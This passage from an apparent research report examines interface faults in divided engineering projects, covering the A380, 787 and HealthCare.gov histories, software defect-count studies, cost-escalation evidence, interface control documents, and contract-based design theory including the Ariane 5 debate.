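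### Other explanations

New technology contributed to the delays of both aircraft. The 787 was the first large airliner with a fuselage made mostly of carbon fiber composite, and its novel batteries later caught fire. In 2009 Boeing postponed the first flight for months to strengthen the joint between the wings and the body. Hart-Smith had named this joint as a traditional trouble spot, and different companies had built the structures on either side of it, though a single company doing all the work could have made the same mistake. The A380's aluminum wire caused trouble because the people modeling the harnesses had not allowed for its behavior. New materials make old interface assumptions less reliable, so it is hard to separate problems caused by new technology from those caused by poor integration.

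Schedule pressure explains much about the decisions to skip checks. Airbus shipped unfinished sections to keep up its production rate, and CMS launched without a complete test because it considered the date fixed. The law required insurance coverage to begin by January 1, but some CMS staff wrongly thought it required the site to open on October 1. Schedule pressure can't explain why QSSI misunderstood the login system or why Hamburg kept its old software, since both problems began much earlier.

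Procurement rules are a weaker explanation for HealthCare.gov's problems. CMS used an existing agreement that limited bidding to 16 companies, and it paid CGI Federal's costs even for correcting defects. GAO considered using the agreement a reasonable way to save time. It criticized CMS mainly for not following existing rules, including one requiring a written strategy for the project.

CMS ordered the data hub in the same month as the core system, under the same agreement and the same type of contract, and both teams used a new method of developing software in short stages. The hub's cost rose from $30 million to $85 million, while the core system's rose from $56 million to $209 million. CMS officials said the hub's requirements had been more stable and that they had been able to give QSSI a prototype and a clear technical framework. They also said the hub was technically easier, so stable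 requirements can't be the only reason it did better. Procurement rules and contractor quality can't fully explain the different results either, since the rules were the same for the hub and the core system, and QSSI built both the hub and the login system.

Other divided projects have gone well. In 2006, while the A380 line was nearly at a standstill, Airbus was on course to deliver a record 430 smaller aircraft. It also built these from sections made in several countries, and assembled some of them at the same site in Hamburg. Their designs were mature, and their teams had been fitting the sections together for years. Hart-Smith admired parts of Airbus's system, such as building all the horizontal tails at one site in Spain, where there was enough work to pay for precise machines. Kuhlmann, Reinhold and colleagues compared outsourcing at Embraer, Bombardier, Airbus and Boeing, and found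 results ranging from very successful to severely delayed.

These successes suggest that dividing a project among many organizations isn't enough to make it fail. They don't show how much risk division adds, because companies may choose to divide the projects that are easiest to divide, and program histories, like accident reports, mostly cover projects that went wrong. Program histories are better at showing how a problem grew. An accident report on HealthCare.gov might have stopped at the overloaded login, but the inspector general's interviews and documents covered five years and revealed the vacant posts, canceled meetings and separate reports behind it.

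These histories are a poor guide to how much each cause contributed. Most of the witnesses had worked on the projects and had reputations to protect. Even if they were all honest, nobody could say how many months of the A380's delay came from the software and how many from the late changes, because each made the other harder to deal with.

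## Defect counts: how common interface faults are and what late discovery costs

Programmers on large software projects log faults individually, including many they fix before any harm occurs. Researchers can use these records to calculate the share of faults that occurred at interfaces, which they can't do from accident reports and program histories. Three of the main studies put the share at 39%, 49% and 68%.

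### Three counts

Basili and Perricone (1982), in *Software Errors and Complexity*, studied a program of about 90,000 lines for planning satellite missions. Its programmers filled in a form for each change, and the researchers examined 231 forms from 33 months. They found 215 errors and sorted them into five types. Interface errors made up 39%, about twice the share of computation errors, the next most common type.

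An error counted as an interface error if it involved something a module used from outside itself, such as a subroutine it called incorrectly or a block of shared memory it declared wrongly. The modules were subroutines and similar small pieces, and a single development group put the program together. Interface faults can therefore be common even when no contract separates the two sides.

The highest figure, 68%, comes from the completed analysis of a large real-time system in *An Empirical Study of Software Interface Faults* (Perry and Evangelist, 1987). *Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System* (Perry and Stieg, 1992) reports a survey of AT&T programmers who had corrected faults in one release of a system of more than a million lines. Each programmer chose the closest of 22 fault types and estimated how hard the fault had been to find and fix. Perry and Stieg classed 16 of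 the types as interface faults, and these made up 49% of the design and coding faults.

The AT&T survey had several weaknesses. Programmers did not return about a third of the questionnaires, and they answered the rest from memory, one to nine months after fixing the faults. Management did not allow the researchers to check the answers. Perry was also developing a tool for managing interfaces, and one aim of his research was to show that such tools were important.

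### Why the shares differ

All three teams used the same one-sentence definition of an interface fault, but it leaves a lot to judgment. Basili and Perricone acknowledged that another analyst might have sorted their errors differently. Adding up the AT&T figures in different ways shows how much these judgments matter.

| What counts as an interface fault | Share of design and coding faults |
|---|---|
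| Only faults that programmers attributed to a badly structured or incomprehensible interface | 11% |
| Also faults that clearly involve other parts or other people's changes, such as unexpected dependencies | 36% |
| Perry and Stieg's grouping, which also includes timing conflicts, error handling and most data-structure faults | 49% |
| Their grouping plus faults from overly complex design or code | 57% |

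The last row is defensible too, because programmers thought formal interface specifications could have prevented some of the complexity faults. Anyone who quotes a single percentage, or a count of failures among groups of AI agents, should say which faults or failures it includes.

The percentages also depend on which reports the researchers count. Design and coding faults made up only 29% of the AT&T reports. The rest included duplicates, faults in the test equipment and reports of problems that turned out not to exist. Interface faults in design and coding were therefore about 14% of all the reports.

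Timing may explain some of the remaining difference. AT&T tracked faults only from the start of testing, after programmers had fixed many mistakes inside their own modules. Basili and Perricone's records began during coding, so they probably include more of these mistakes, which would lower the interface share.

A high share of interface faults also doesn't necessarily mean a project handles interfaces badly. Suppose a project has 100 faults, 40 of them at interfaces. If better programming halves the other 60, the interface share rises from 40% to 57%, though the number of interface faults hasn't changed.

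### Which interface faults took longest to fix

In the AT&T survey, interface faults were about as hard to find as other faults but harder to fix. They made up 49% of the faults and 56% of the estimated repair effort, so on average each took about a third more effort to fix than other faults.

For example, programmers could reproduce at will 78% of the faults caused by unexpected dependencies on other parts of the system, but 38% of these faults took six days or more to fix, compared with 14% of faults in a module's own functions. Timing conflicts over shared data were both hard to fix and hard to reproduce, and programmers could reproduce only 12% of them at will.

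Perry and Stieg also found that about 80% of the faults caused by missing requirements were interface faults. Ambiguous requirements and designs led slightly more often to faults inside a module than to interface faults. Programmers who read an ambiguous sentence have a reason to ask what it means, but nothing prompts them to ask about one that is missing.

When asked for the single best way to prevent each interface fault, the programmers chose formal interface specifications for only about 11% of the faults. They chose walk-throughs, in which people talk through how the parts of an application interact, for about 24%. Nobody tested these opinions, but they suggest that better specifications are only part of the remedy.

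### Communication between teams

Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, examined 87 safety-related software errors from Voyager and 122 from Galileo, two NASA missions to the outer planets. Engineers had found all of them during integration and system testing. Lutz traced each error from the fault in the program back to the human mistake behind it, and then to the weakness in the project that had made the mistake likely.

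The interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between a development team and people outside it, often between programmers and systems engineers. Far fewer came from poor communication within a team. Programmers lacked documentation of how the hardware behaved, or other people had not written down or passed on the interface specifications. The other safety-related faults came mainly from misunderstanding what the software was required to do.

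One would expect some of this pattern anyway. Managers often draw team boundaries along interfaces, so the person who understands the other side usually works for another team. Members of the same team may also clear up misunderstandings in conversation before testing starts, so those never enter the records. But if conversation has this effect, it would support Lutz's advice to divide responsibility "without modularizing communication about the system under development".

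Commercial products had similar problems. *A case history analysis of software error cause-effect relationships* (1991) covers about 700 errors in four measurement and control products. Two of the four main ways errors arose involved misunderstandings of hardware and software interface specifications.

Lutz and Mikulski, in *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, later studied 326 reports of unexpected behavior from tests of NASA's twin Mars Exploration Rovers. In 65 of them, the project had discovered a new requirement or a misunderstanding of an existing one. The new requirements came most often from subtle dependencies between pieces of software or between software and hardware. For example, one component had to wait until a motor had finished its initial movement.

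Some of the reports described software that was working correctly. One tester expected a component to reject commands sent while it was switched off, but it carried them out when it restarted, as it was supposed to. Lutz and Mikulski still wanted such behavior documented, because the people flying the spacecraft might make the same assumption as the tester, with worse results.

### How costs grow

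Many engineers believe that a fault costs far more to fix the longer it stays in a system. A change to one sentence of a specification can require changes to hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of manuals. When the fault is in an interface, teams on both sides may have built on it. *Upstream Decisions, Downstream Costs* gives a widely repeated estimate by Barry Boehm and Philip Papaccio that an error made early in a software project costs 50 to 200 times as much to correct late in the project.

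Boehm's best-known evidence that defects cost more to fix when found late, published in 1976 and in a 1981 book, came from large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced nearly every later citation they found to that book or to Boehm's related work. They found only nine sources that used data from real projects, and they could not get the original data points to check. Boehm had also reported that costs rose less steeply on small projects, which the popular version of the claim usually omits.

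*Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues, 2004) estimated how much more it costs to fix a requirements error later in a project, for systems that combine hardware and software, such as spacecraft and military aircraft. It set the cost of a fix during the requirements phase at 1 and used three methods to estimate the cost in later phases.

The Doppler requirement missing from the Huygens probe can illustrate their factors. Suppose adding it at the start would have taken two working days.

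| When the project finds the error | Cost factor | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 1 | 2 |
| Design | 3–8 | 6–16 |
| Building | 7–16 | 14–32 |
| Integration and testing | 21–78 | 42–156 |
| Operation | 29 to more than 1,500 | 58 to more than 3,000 |

Catching the error at the requirements stage would save 40 to 154 days compared with catching it during integration. A 20-day early review would therefore save as much time as it took, on average, if it had a 50% chance of finding an error that would save 40 days, or a 13% chance of finding one that would save 154. If the error would otherwise survive until the spacecraft was in flight, a much smaller chance could be enough.

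These factors are estimates for a type of project, and the range for errors found in operation is too wide to predict the cost of any particular error. The Huygens fault shows why the range might be so wide. It could have been easily repaired by radio, but because of a single design choice, Cassini had to fly a new path instead.

The average costs of early and late repairs are also hard to compare because projects find different kinds of error at each stage. Glass (1981), in *Persistent Software Errors*, found that errors surviving until late in development were mostly cases of omitted logic, where the code was simpler than the problem required. Such errors might have been expensive to fix at any stage, so a higher average cost for late repairs could partly reflect harder errors as well as the delay.

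### The evidence against a steep increase

Menzies and colleagues studied 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found that resolving a problem in a later phase did not take consistently or substantially more effort than resolving it soon after it arose. They suggested that late fixes may commonly have taken more effort in the 1970s, when programmers used punched cards, and that modern tools have since made software easier to change.

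They counted late repairs as costing "very much more" only if the effort in a later phase exceeded the total effort in all the earlier phases. If repairs took 10, 15, 20 and 40 minutes in four successive phases, the last would take four times as long as the first but still not qualify, because the first three add up to 45. This strict definition probably doesn't explain the whole finding, though, because the researchers also reported no significant increase in the overwhelming majority of their results.

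All 171 projects used the Team Software Process, a development method from the Software Engineering Institute, where two of the researchers worked. Menzies and colleagues argued that the method mainly improves how teams record their work and could not by itself eliminate a widespread problem. They may be right, but teams willing to record their work this carefully may also be unusually good at preventing expensive faults.

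The finding is good evidence against applying Boehm's multipliers to every software project. It is much weaker evidence against applying them to aircraft and spacecraft, because a programmer can correct a program once and copy the new version, while workers have to alter each finished aircraft separately, as they did with the A380's wiring.

Contracts can also make late changes expensive, as Hart-Smith warned, and a study of programmers' repair times would miss most of that cost. Neither Menzies et al. nor Stecklein et al. isolated the effect of dividing work between companies. It seems reasonable to expect costs to rise more steeply when work is divided this way, especially for hardware, but old software data don't justify assuming a factor of 100.

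### Software failures in aerospace since 1962

*Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, a more recent NASA study by Prokop, classifies 55 software failures that occurred in use between 1962 and 2023, nine-tenths of them in aerospace. In 85% of the incidents, the software produced wrong output instead of stopping. This matters at an interface because a timer can detect that a part has stopped sending output, but the receiving part needs another way to catch a wrong value that looks plausible.

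Prokop judged that adding code could have prevented 40% of the incidents. Tests that only check software against its written requirements can't reliably reveal that code is missing if nobody thought to require it. In 2007, for example, F-22 fighters on their first deployment had a software failure at the international date line. Prokop asked whether engineers should have written a requirement about crossing it or whether realistic testing would have been a better way to find the problem.

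Prokop's study can't show what share of the incidents were interface failures, because its classification has no category for them. It attributes 58% of the incidents to the code itself, 16% to stored data, 15% to sensor input and 11% to commands. Adding the last three to get 42% wouldn't give the interface share, because interface failures are spread across the categories. Ariane 5 is counted as a code error, and Mars Climate Orbiter's mismatched units are counted as a data error. These choices make sense for Prokop's purpose, which was to classify how software misbehaved, and the study deliberately left root causes aside.

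### What the records miss

Unlike accident reports, such as those on Ariane 5 and the 737 MAX, defect records include problems that engineers solved routinely. AT&T's programmers fixed 78% of their design and coding faults within five days. Interface faults took more effort to fix on average, but most of those fixes were also routine.

The records don't weigh faults by their consequences, however, so an error that could destroy a spacecraft counts the same as one that misprints a label. They may also undercount interface faults that involve two people's work, because the programmer filling in the form may not know what the other person did. Basili and Perricone found a similar problem when they reviewed their forms, and the share of errors attributed to an earlier faulty correction rose from 2% to 6%. The programmers had probably not known about the earlier correction, which could have been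 months old or made by someone else.

None of these researchers compared the same system built in a few large pieces and in many small ones. The closest evidence comes from Basili and Perricone, who found 16 errors per 1,000 lines in modules of up to 50 executable lines, and 6.4 in modules of more than 200. They thought the most likely explanation was that interface errors were spread evenly across modules, so a small module had about as many as a large one in fewer lines. If so, dividing a program into more modules would lead to more errors. But they also suggested that programmers might have written the large modules more carefully, or that the large modules still contained undiscovered errors.

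## Engineering practice: interface control documents and interface management

Aerospace and defense projects try to prevent interface faults by writing down each interface, controlling changes to it and testing both sides against the same text. The central record is the interface control document (ICD), an agreed, version-controlled description of what crosses an interface and in what form. NASA was teaching this method by 1997 (Lalli, Kastner and Hartt, *Training Manual for Elements of Interface Definition and Control*). The main steps are similar in NASA's current handbook and in the Department of Defense's *Systems Engineering Guidebook* (2022).

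### Finding the interfaces

NASA's engineers start from the concept of operations, a description of how people will use the system. For each exchange, they identify where it begins and ends, what triggers it, and anything unusual about it.

An N-squared chart helps them avoid missing any. It has a row and a column for each of the system's n parts, and each box shows what the part in that row sends to the part in that column. An imaginary Mars lander with four parts might have this chart:

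| From / to | Radar | Motion sensor | Guidance computer | Thrusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | – | Nothing | Distance to the ground | Nothing |
| Motion sensor | Nothing | – | Rotation rate | Nothing |
| Guidance computer | On and off commands | Nothing | – | Firing commands |
| Thrusters | Exhaust in the radar beam | Vibration | Tank pressure | – |

Four parts give 16 boxes, or 12 without the diagonal. In general, n parts give n(n − 1) boxes to fill, twice the number of pairs, because each direction gets its own box. The five boxes marked "nothing" are also useful, because someone had to decide that nothing crosses there. Exhaust and vibration are side effects that a list of data connections would omit.

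The chart can't show interfaces with a part the engineers left out. This lander also needs a parachute, which would add eight boxes. One of them would cover how the parachute swings the motion sensor, an effect that Schiaparelli's engineers misjudged.

### Writing the entry

The engineers then set requirements for each interface. An interface requirements document states what the interface has to achieve, and the ICD records the design both sides have agreed on. If a component already exists, its supplier may write the interface description without the buyer, who then has to design around it. The Department of Defense expects ICDs to cover every internal and external interface by the time a project has divided the system's requirements among its parts, usually at the preliminary design review, before detailed design.

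An entry for the lander's rotation rate might look like this, with invented figures:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Rotation rate about the vertical axis, positive when clockwise seen from above |
| Unit | Degrees per second |
| Range | −200 to +200 |
| Rate | 100 readings per second |
| Delay | At most 5 milliseconds from measurement to arrival |
| Accuracy | Within 0.05 degrees per second across the whole range |
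| When invalid | Outside the range, the sensor sends the nearest limit and sets a flag, which stays set until 50 milliseconds after the rate returns to the range. The computer must not treat a flagged value as a measurement |
| Conditions of use | Parachute descent and landing, from −40 to +60 °C. Not tested above 300 degrees per second |
| Owners | The supplier's sensor engineer and the lead engineer for guidance software |

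The guidance team can use these figures before anyone has built a sensor. At 200 degrees per second, a delay of 5 milliseconds leaves the computer's estimate of the lander's orientation 1 degree behind. A constant error of 0.05 degrees per second adds up to 6 degrees over a two-minute descent. A brief swing beyond the sensor's range leaves the computer without a valid reading for at least 50 milliseconds, during which the lander could turn about 10 degrees. If the landing software can tolerate an error of only 5 degrees, the team knows it needs a better sensor or a second source of information.

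### Controlling changes

Once both sides have approved the ICD, neither should change it alone. Suppose the supplier adds a filter that makes the readings smoother and more accurate but increases the delay from 5 to 25 milliseconds. The format is the same, but at 200 degrees per second the estimate is now 5 degrees behind instead of 1. Only the guidance team can say whether the lander can tolerate that, so the team has to review the supplier's changes.

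The review should also cover changes in how people use a component, such as Ariane 5's new flight path. A rule that required review only for edits to the ICD would have missed that change.

NASA and the Department of Defense both assign the detailed work to an interface working group, with engineers from each side of the interface. The group defines the interface, resolves technical problems and works out what a proposed change would do. A change control board then usually decides for the whole project. NASA also wants a record of the assumptions behind each decision to approve or deny an interface change. Such a record might have shown reviewers why Ariane's engineers had left three variables unprotected.

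Where an interface needs joint approval, NASA requires it to be unanimous. This protects a side that did not ask for a change, but it also lets either side block the change, perhaps because the work would cost that side money. Engineers in a working group can't settle a dispute about who pays. The Department of Defense's *MIL-HDBK-61A*, an older handbook on managing changes, makes the government the arbitrator when a dispute requires changes to contracts. SAE International, which publishes aerospace standards, bases its interface control plan on formal agreements that give members authority to take part in decisions. Formal authority may not be enough, since HealthCare.gov's change board often canceled its meetings.

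The Department of Defense also recommends that projects manage important interfaces as separate items, each under its own change control. If a defense organization publishes the ICD, the government controls the interface without needing a company's license. It can then update one system without disrupting those connected to it.

### Testing each side and then the pair

Each team can also test its own side of the interface against the ICD. The supplier can put the motion sensor on a turntable, spin it faster than 200 degrees per second and measure how long the flag lasts. The guidance team can feed its software readings that are late, missing or flagged.

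The teams still need to connect the real sensor to the real computer and repeat the difficult cases, because they may have read the document differently or the document itself may be wrong. Checking only the connections and signals, as Schiaparelli's engineers did, would not be enough.

### Do projects that follow these practices do better?

Handbooks show what experienced engineers recommend, but not how well it works. *The Business Case for Systems Engineering Study* (Elm and Goldenson, 2012) looked for evidence in a survey of 148 projects, mostly in the American defense industry. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) ran the survey with the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA) and a professional society. Respondents reported whether their project had produced particular documents, such as ICDs, and how good those documents were. They also reported how well the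 project was meeting its budget, schedule and technical requirements.

Elm and Goldenson divided the projects into rough thirds by the quality of their systems engineering, and again by performance. The top performance group included 57% of the projects with the best systems engineering but only 15% of those with the weakest.

They summarized such relationships with a statistic called gamma, which is calculated from every pair of projects that fall into different groups on both measures. If the project with better systems engineering performs better in P pairs and worse in Q pairs, gamma is (P − Q)/(P + Q). The overall gamma was 0.49, which means the project with better systems engineering performed better in about 75% of these pairs.

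| Practice | All 148 projects | 73 less challenging projects | 75 more challenging projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All systems engineering | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Verification | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Architecture, including interface descriptions | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Configuration management, including change control | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Integration | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.42 |

The relationships were stronger on challenging projects, where one would expect interfaces to cause more trouble. On the easier projects, the figures for configuration management and integration could well be due to chance. None of the figures isolates the effect of ICDs, since only two of the five architecture questions concerned interface descriptions. The integration score came from a single question.

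Self-reported data are the survey's main weakness. The same respondents described their project's documents and its results, so an optimistic manager could raise both scores. Elm and Goldenson tried to limit this bias by keeping the answers anonymous and combining several measures of performance, including budget figures. But the median project was 71% complete, so many of the results were forecasts.

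The sample was not random either. Inquiries to more than 10,000 members of two professional societies led to only 179 survey invitations, and the reported response rate of at least 55% counts only the people who were invited. Companies that were proud of their systems engineering may have been more willing to take part.

Even with a perfect sample, it would be hard to tell whether good ICDs cause good results. Experienced staff might write good ICDs and also deliver on time for other reasons, and a project in trouble might stop updating its documents. The survey is decent evidence that good interface practice and good results go together, but it can't show how much the documents contribute. *The Business Case for Systems Engineering* (Goldenson and Elm, 2014) also found that the effectiveness of systems engineering differed significantly between defense and other projects, so the figures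 may not carry over to other industries.

### How much to spend

In *Systems engineering return on investment*, Honour (2013) estimated that the median program would do best by spending 14.4% of its total cost on systems engineering. The median in his data was only 8.5%, according to *Value of SE* (2013), a presentation from his company, Honourcode. For system integration alone, the estimated optimum was 2.8% and the median was 1.5%.

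IfSE's *Z3 Guide* summarises Honour's analysis of 90 projects. Projects that spent 1% on systems engineering overran their budgets by 53% on average, and each extra dollar spent on it would have saved about $7. At 7%, the average overrun was 15%, and an extra dollar would have saved $3.50. Between those two levels, each additional percentage point of spending went with an average of slightly more than six fewer points of overrun.

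These ratios are also correlations, so they don't guarantee a return. One of Honour's three measures of success, stakeholders' overall view of the program, is partly a matter of opinion. His optimum figures for eight separate activities add up to 19.5% of program cost, well above his 14.4% for all of them together, so a manager can't simply use the activity figures as a budget.

Elm and Goldenson tested for a straight-line relationship between performance and the share of engineering effort that went to systems engineering, and found none. This could still be consistent with Honour's estimate that performance rises to a peak and then falls, because a straight line fitted to projects on both sides of the peak can be flat. Their median project devoted 15% of its engineering effort to systems engineering, which is close to Honour's optimum. The comparison is rough, because they measured a share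 of one-time engineering work and he measured a share of total program cost.

Older NASA data are consistent with Honour's. Werner Gruhl of NASA's comptroller's office found smaller overruns on programs that put more of their effort into the early phases. A lecture by Davies reproduces a chart of 32 programs, in which the fitted curve accounts for about half of the variation in overruns. Some programs may have been easier both to define early and to build, which could also explain the correlation.

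### How the documents fail

An ICD becomes stale when engineers change a component without updating the document, or when the two sides work from different versions. About 87% of respondents to Elm and Goldenson's survey agreed that their project kept accurate, up-to-date interface descriptions (reported in the companion volume). The real share is probably lower, because people may not know that their own project's descriptions are out of date. An audit that compares the finished component with its documents is better evidence, and the Department of Defense requires projects to plan for such checks.

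About 28% of respondents did not agree that their project kept accurate descriptions of operating concepts and scenarios, compared with 13% for interface descriptions. Engineers use those scenarios to find interfaces and to set the conditions of use. If the scenarios are inaccurate, engineers can write a precise ICD for a sensor and still plan for the wrong flight conditions.

A project can also produce good documents that people don't follow, as happened with the units specified for Mars Climate Orbiter. Elm and Goldenson found in their survey that companies with a separate systems engineering department produced somewhat better documents than companies that spread the work across departments, but their projects performed about the same. The researchers suggested a milder form of the same problem, that a separate department's documents might have less influence on the rest of the project.

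The survey's own figures suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the difference in documents was small. Given the survey's overall relationship between systems engineering and performance, a difference that small would put about 32% of the projects with a separate department in the bottom group for performance, compared with 36% of the others. The actual figures were 32% and 35%. This part of the survey is therefore not good evidence of compliance on paper, although that is a real problem.

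The hardest errors to prevent come from facts that nobody thought to record. A standard template helps because an empty field for delay or invalid data prompts someone to ask, but only if the template includes the right fields. The Huygens partners would have needed one for how the probe's motion changed the data rate, which they had not realized was a problem. Engineers can add such a field after a failure, so templates are probably better at preventing old mistakes than new ones. To catch new ones, projects still depend on realistic tests and on conversations between the teams on either side of the interface.

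### Shared digital models

Many projects are trying to replace separate documents with a shared digital model. Engineers enter the sensor's 5-millisecond delay once and link it to the guidance software, the landing requirements and the tests. They can generate the ICD from the model. If the supplier proposes 25 milliseconds, the modeling tool can list everything linked to the old figure. Vipavetz and colleagues described in 2016 how a NASA flight project managed its interfaces with such a model.

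This should reduce the number of stale copies, but it won't supply a missing fact. It can also spread a mistake to everyone who uses the model, as Airbus's faulty mock-up of the A380 did.

Companies also need a common language to share models, and the industry standard is the Systems Modeling Language (SysML). PPI's *SyEN 148 August Edition 2025* (2025), a systems engineering newsletter, reports that the consortium behind SysML gave final approval to version 2 on July 22, 2025. The approval included a more precise foundation for the language and a standard way for programs to access models. These changes should help partners with different software work together, and may make it easier for computers to check specifications.

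The US defense department, now called the Department of War, is encouraging the change. Its Office of Systems Engineering & Architecture published *Systems Modeling Language Version 2 Transition Guidance* in February 2026. *Engineering of Defense Systems*, which the office published in January 2026, recommends combining digital models with traditional engineering rigor.

*A Review of DoW Systems Engineering Modernization Activity* (Ofori and LeGrand, 2026) summarizes an effort that began in 2021 to understand why the department's digital transformation was delayed and to speed it up, using workshops, interviews with engineers and surveys. These methods can show why organizations have been slow to change, but not whether shared models prevent interface faults. To establish that, researchers would need to compare fault records from similar projects that did and did not use shared models.

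## Formal theory: software contracts and assume-guarantee reasoning

A shared digital model can list everything linked to a changed figure, but an engineer still has to decide whether the parts fit together. Computer scientists have automated part of that decision. Engineers write a formal contract for each part, stating what it requires and what it delivers if those requirements are met, and a program checks whether the contracts are compatible.

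### Design by contract

In *Applying "Design by Contract"*, Meyer (1992) explained the idea with a courier service in Paris. The customer must hand over a package of no more than 5 kg, with no side longer than 2 meters, and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours and can't add conditions later, but owes nothing if the package is too heavy or the customer hasn't paid.

Meyer applied the same reasoning to software. The code that calls a routine is the client, and the routine is the supplier. Suppose a routine adds an item to a queue that can hold 100 items.

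| Condition | Meaning | Example | Who is to blame if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition | What must be true when the client calls the routine | The queue is not full | The client |
| Postcondition | What must be true when the routine finishes | The queue has one more item than before | The supplier |
| Invariant | What must be true whenever a client can use the queue | It holds between 0 and 100 items | The supplier, whose routines must all keep it true |

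Meyer's method makes either the client or the routine responsible for each condition, never both. For example, either the client makes sure the queue has room or the routine deals with a full queue. Textbooks often advised programmers to check for errors on both sides of a call, in case one side forgot, but Meyer thought this filled programs with extra code that could itself go wrong. A rule like Meyer's would have exposed the gap in the early draft of the A-7 agreement, which left unclear which side corrected the raw readings.

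Contracts also determine when one provider can replace another. A courier who accepts packages of up to 10 kg and delivers in three hours can take over the job because no customer will be worse off, but one who accepts only 3 kg can't. In general, a replacement must require no more of its clients than the original did and deliver at least as much.

### Assume-guarantee contracts

Meyer's contracts describe single calls. Engineers can use assume-guarantee contracts to describe parts that run continuously and affect one another, such as a sensor and a guidance computer. Each contract is written (A, G), where A is what the part assumes about its surroundings and G is what it guarantees if A is true. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Damm and colleagues, 2018) sets out the theory at length.

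*Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (Damera, Matheu and Baras, 2026) defines a behavior as one complete history of the system, with a value for every variable at every moment, and defines the assumption A and the guarantee G as sets of behaviors. A part doesn't have to meet its guarantee when its assumption fails. Theorists express this with saturated contracts, in which G also includes every behavior that violates A.

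As with replacement couriers, one contract refines another if it has weaker assumptions and stronger guarantees. In symbols, (A1, G1) refines (A2, G2) if A1 contains A2 and G2 contains G1.

Composition combines the contracts of two connected parts into one contract for the pair. For saturated contracts, the result is:

((A1 and A2) or not (G1 and G2), G1 and G2)

The second half means that the pair guarantees everything each part guarantees. The first half is what the pair still needs from its surroundings. It requires only that both assumptions hold whenever both parts meet their guarantees. This is weaker than requiring "A1 and A2", because one part may already provide what the other needs.

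### Checking two rockets

Suppose a sensor unit guarantees valid orientation data on the assumption that a certain value never exceeds 32,767, the largest number a 16-bit signed integer can hold. An old rocket guarantees that the value will stay at or below 10,000, and a new, faster rocket guarantees that it will stay at or below 50,000. Neither rocket makes any assumptions. The two rocket figures are invented, and the example ignores negative values.

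The old rocket passes. As long as it meets its guarantee, the value is at least 22,767 below the unit's limit, and the formula requires no further guarantees. The new rocket gives a different result.

| Value on the new rocket | Does the unit's assumption hold? | Do both parts keep their promises? | Is the pair's assumption met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 32,767 | Yes | Yes, if the data are valid | Yes |
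| 32,768 to 50,000 | No | Yes, because the unit owes nothing | No |
| Above 50,000 | No | No, the rocket has broken its promise | Yes |

In the middle row, both parts keep their promises and the rocket can still lose its orientation data. The pair works only if something else keeps the value out of that range, and nothing else can. The engineers need valid data on every flight, without that extra assumption, so the pair's contract doesn't refine the system's contract. They can reject the pairing before launch. (The last row counts as "yes" because such values can't occur while the rocket keeps its promise.)

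A unit that stores the value in a 32-bit integer could solve the problem. Its assumption is much weaker and its guarantee is the same, so it refines the old unit's contract and can replace that unit on either rocket.

Engineers can also calculate what a missing part has to do. An operation called the quotient takes the contracts of the system and its existing parts, and gives the least strict contract for the missing part with which the system still meets its contract. If the old unit is chosen first, the rocket's contract would be to keep the value at or below 32,767, provided the unit meets its guarantee. Damera and colleagues use the quotient to write requirements for components that a language model will build.

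This is useful when different companies build the parts. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023) describes a company that builds one part itself and orders another from a supplier. If each part meets its contract and the two contracts compose correctly, the company knows the combined system meets its specification. The supplier wouldn't need to reveal its design. Alenia, for example, could have kept the design of its Huygens receiver secret and still declared the range of symbol rates it could follow, though someone would have had to think to include it.

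### Would a contract have saved Ariane 5?

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, argued that the first Ariane 5 failed because engineers reused Ariane 4 software without a precise specification of its limits. They proposed a precondition for the routine that converted the horizontal bias, requiring it to be no greater than a stated maximum. Asked whether contracts would have prevented the crash, they answered "probably yes" and gave three reasons:

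- Testers could have switched on automatic checks of the precondition.
- The computer could have kept checking during flight, although they thought its limited capacity would probably have ruled this out.
- Most importantly, reviewers would have compared every call with the precondition and immediately seen that Ariane 5 violated it.

Checking the precondition during flight would not have helped by itself, because a violation would have raised an error, and the unit's specification required it to shut down after any error.

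Ken Garlington, who had worked on flight control software for the F-16 and F-22, disputed the other two reasons. His *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (Garlington, 1997) broke the argument about reviewers into steps. Someone had to write the precondition correctly. The reviewers then had to have the right expertise, read the code, examine the precondition carefully among many others, and have the data to see that it would fail.

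If these five steps are independent, each needs about an 87% chance on average for all five to have a 50% chance of happening. The last step was far less likely than that, because the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. Garlington pointed out that a reviewer from the main contractor might have had the trajectory but might also have helped decide to omit it.

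The check would not have caught the overflow in testing either, because nobody ran the unit with the Ariane 5 trajectory. If they had, the overflow would have shown up even without a contract. Garlington also worried about switching off the checks before flight, since this changes a program's timing and can introduce faults that the tests didn't cover.

He then found mistakes in the proposed precondition. It described a conversion from one integer to another, but the real error occurred when the software converted a floating-point number to an integer, so the check would have come too late. It also set no lower limit, so it would have accepted negative numbers too far below zero to store. The correct upper limit would also depend on how the stored integer was scaled. If each unit represented 10 units of the original value, the limit would be 327,670 instead of 32,767.

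The precondition was a short illustration in a two-page article, so it would be unfair to judge it as finished flight software. But experts on contracts wrote it, and they already knew what had gone wrong, so its mistakes are good evidence that a contract can be wrong.

Jézéquel later published a collection of reactions to the article. Dewar, an advocate of the Ada language used on Ariane, agreed that clear interface requirements were valuable but found the claim about Eiffel, Meyer's programming language, "entirely unconvincing". Jézéquel's own reply is easier to defend than the article's "probably yes". He wrote that contracts were neither sufficient nor strictly necessary to prevent the crash, but that engineers have to check a component's specification before reusing it in a new setting.

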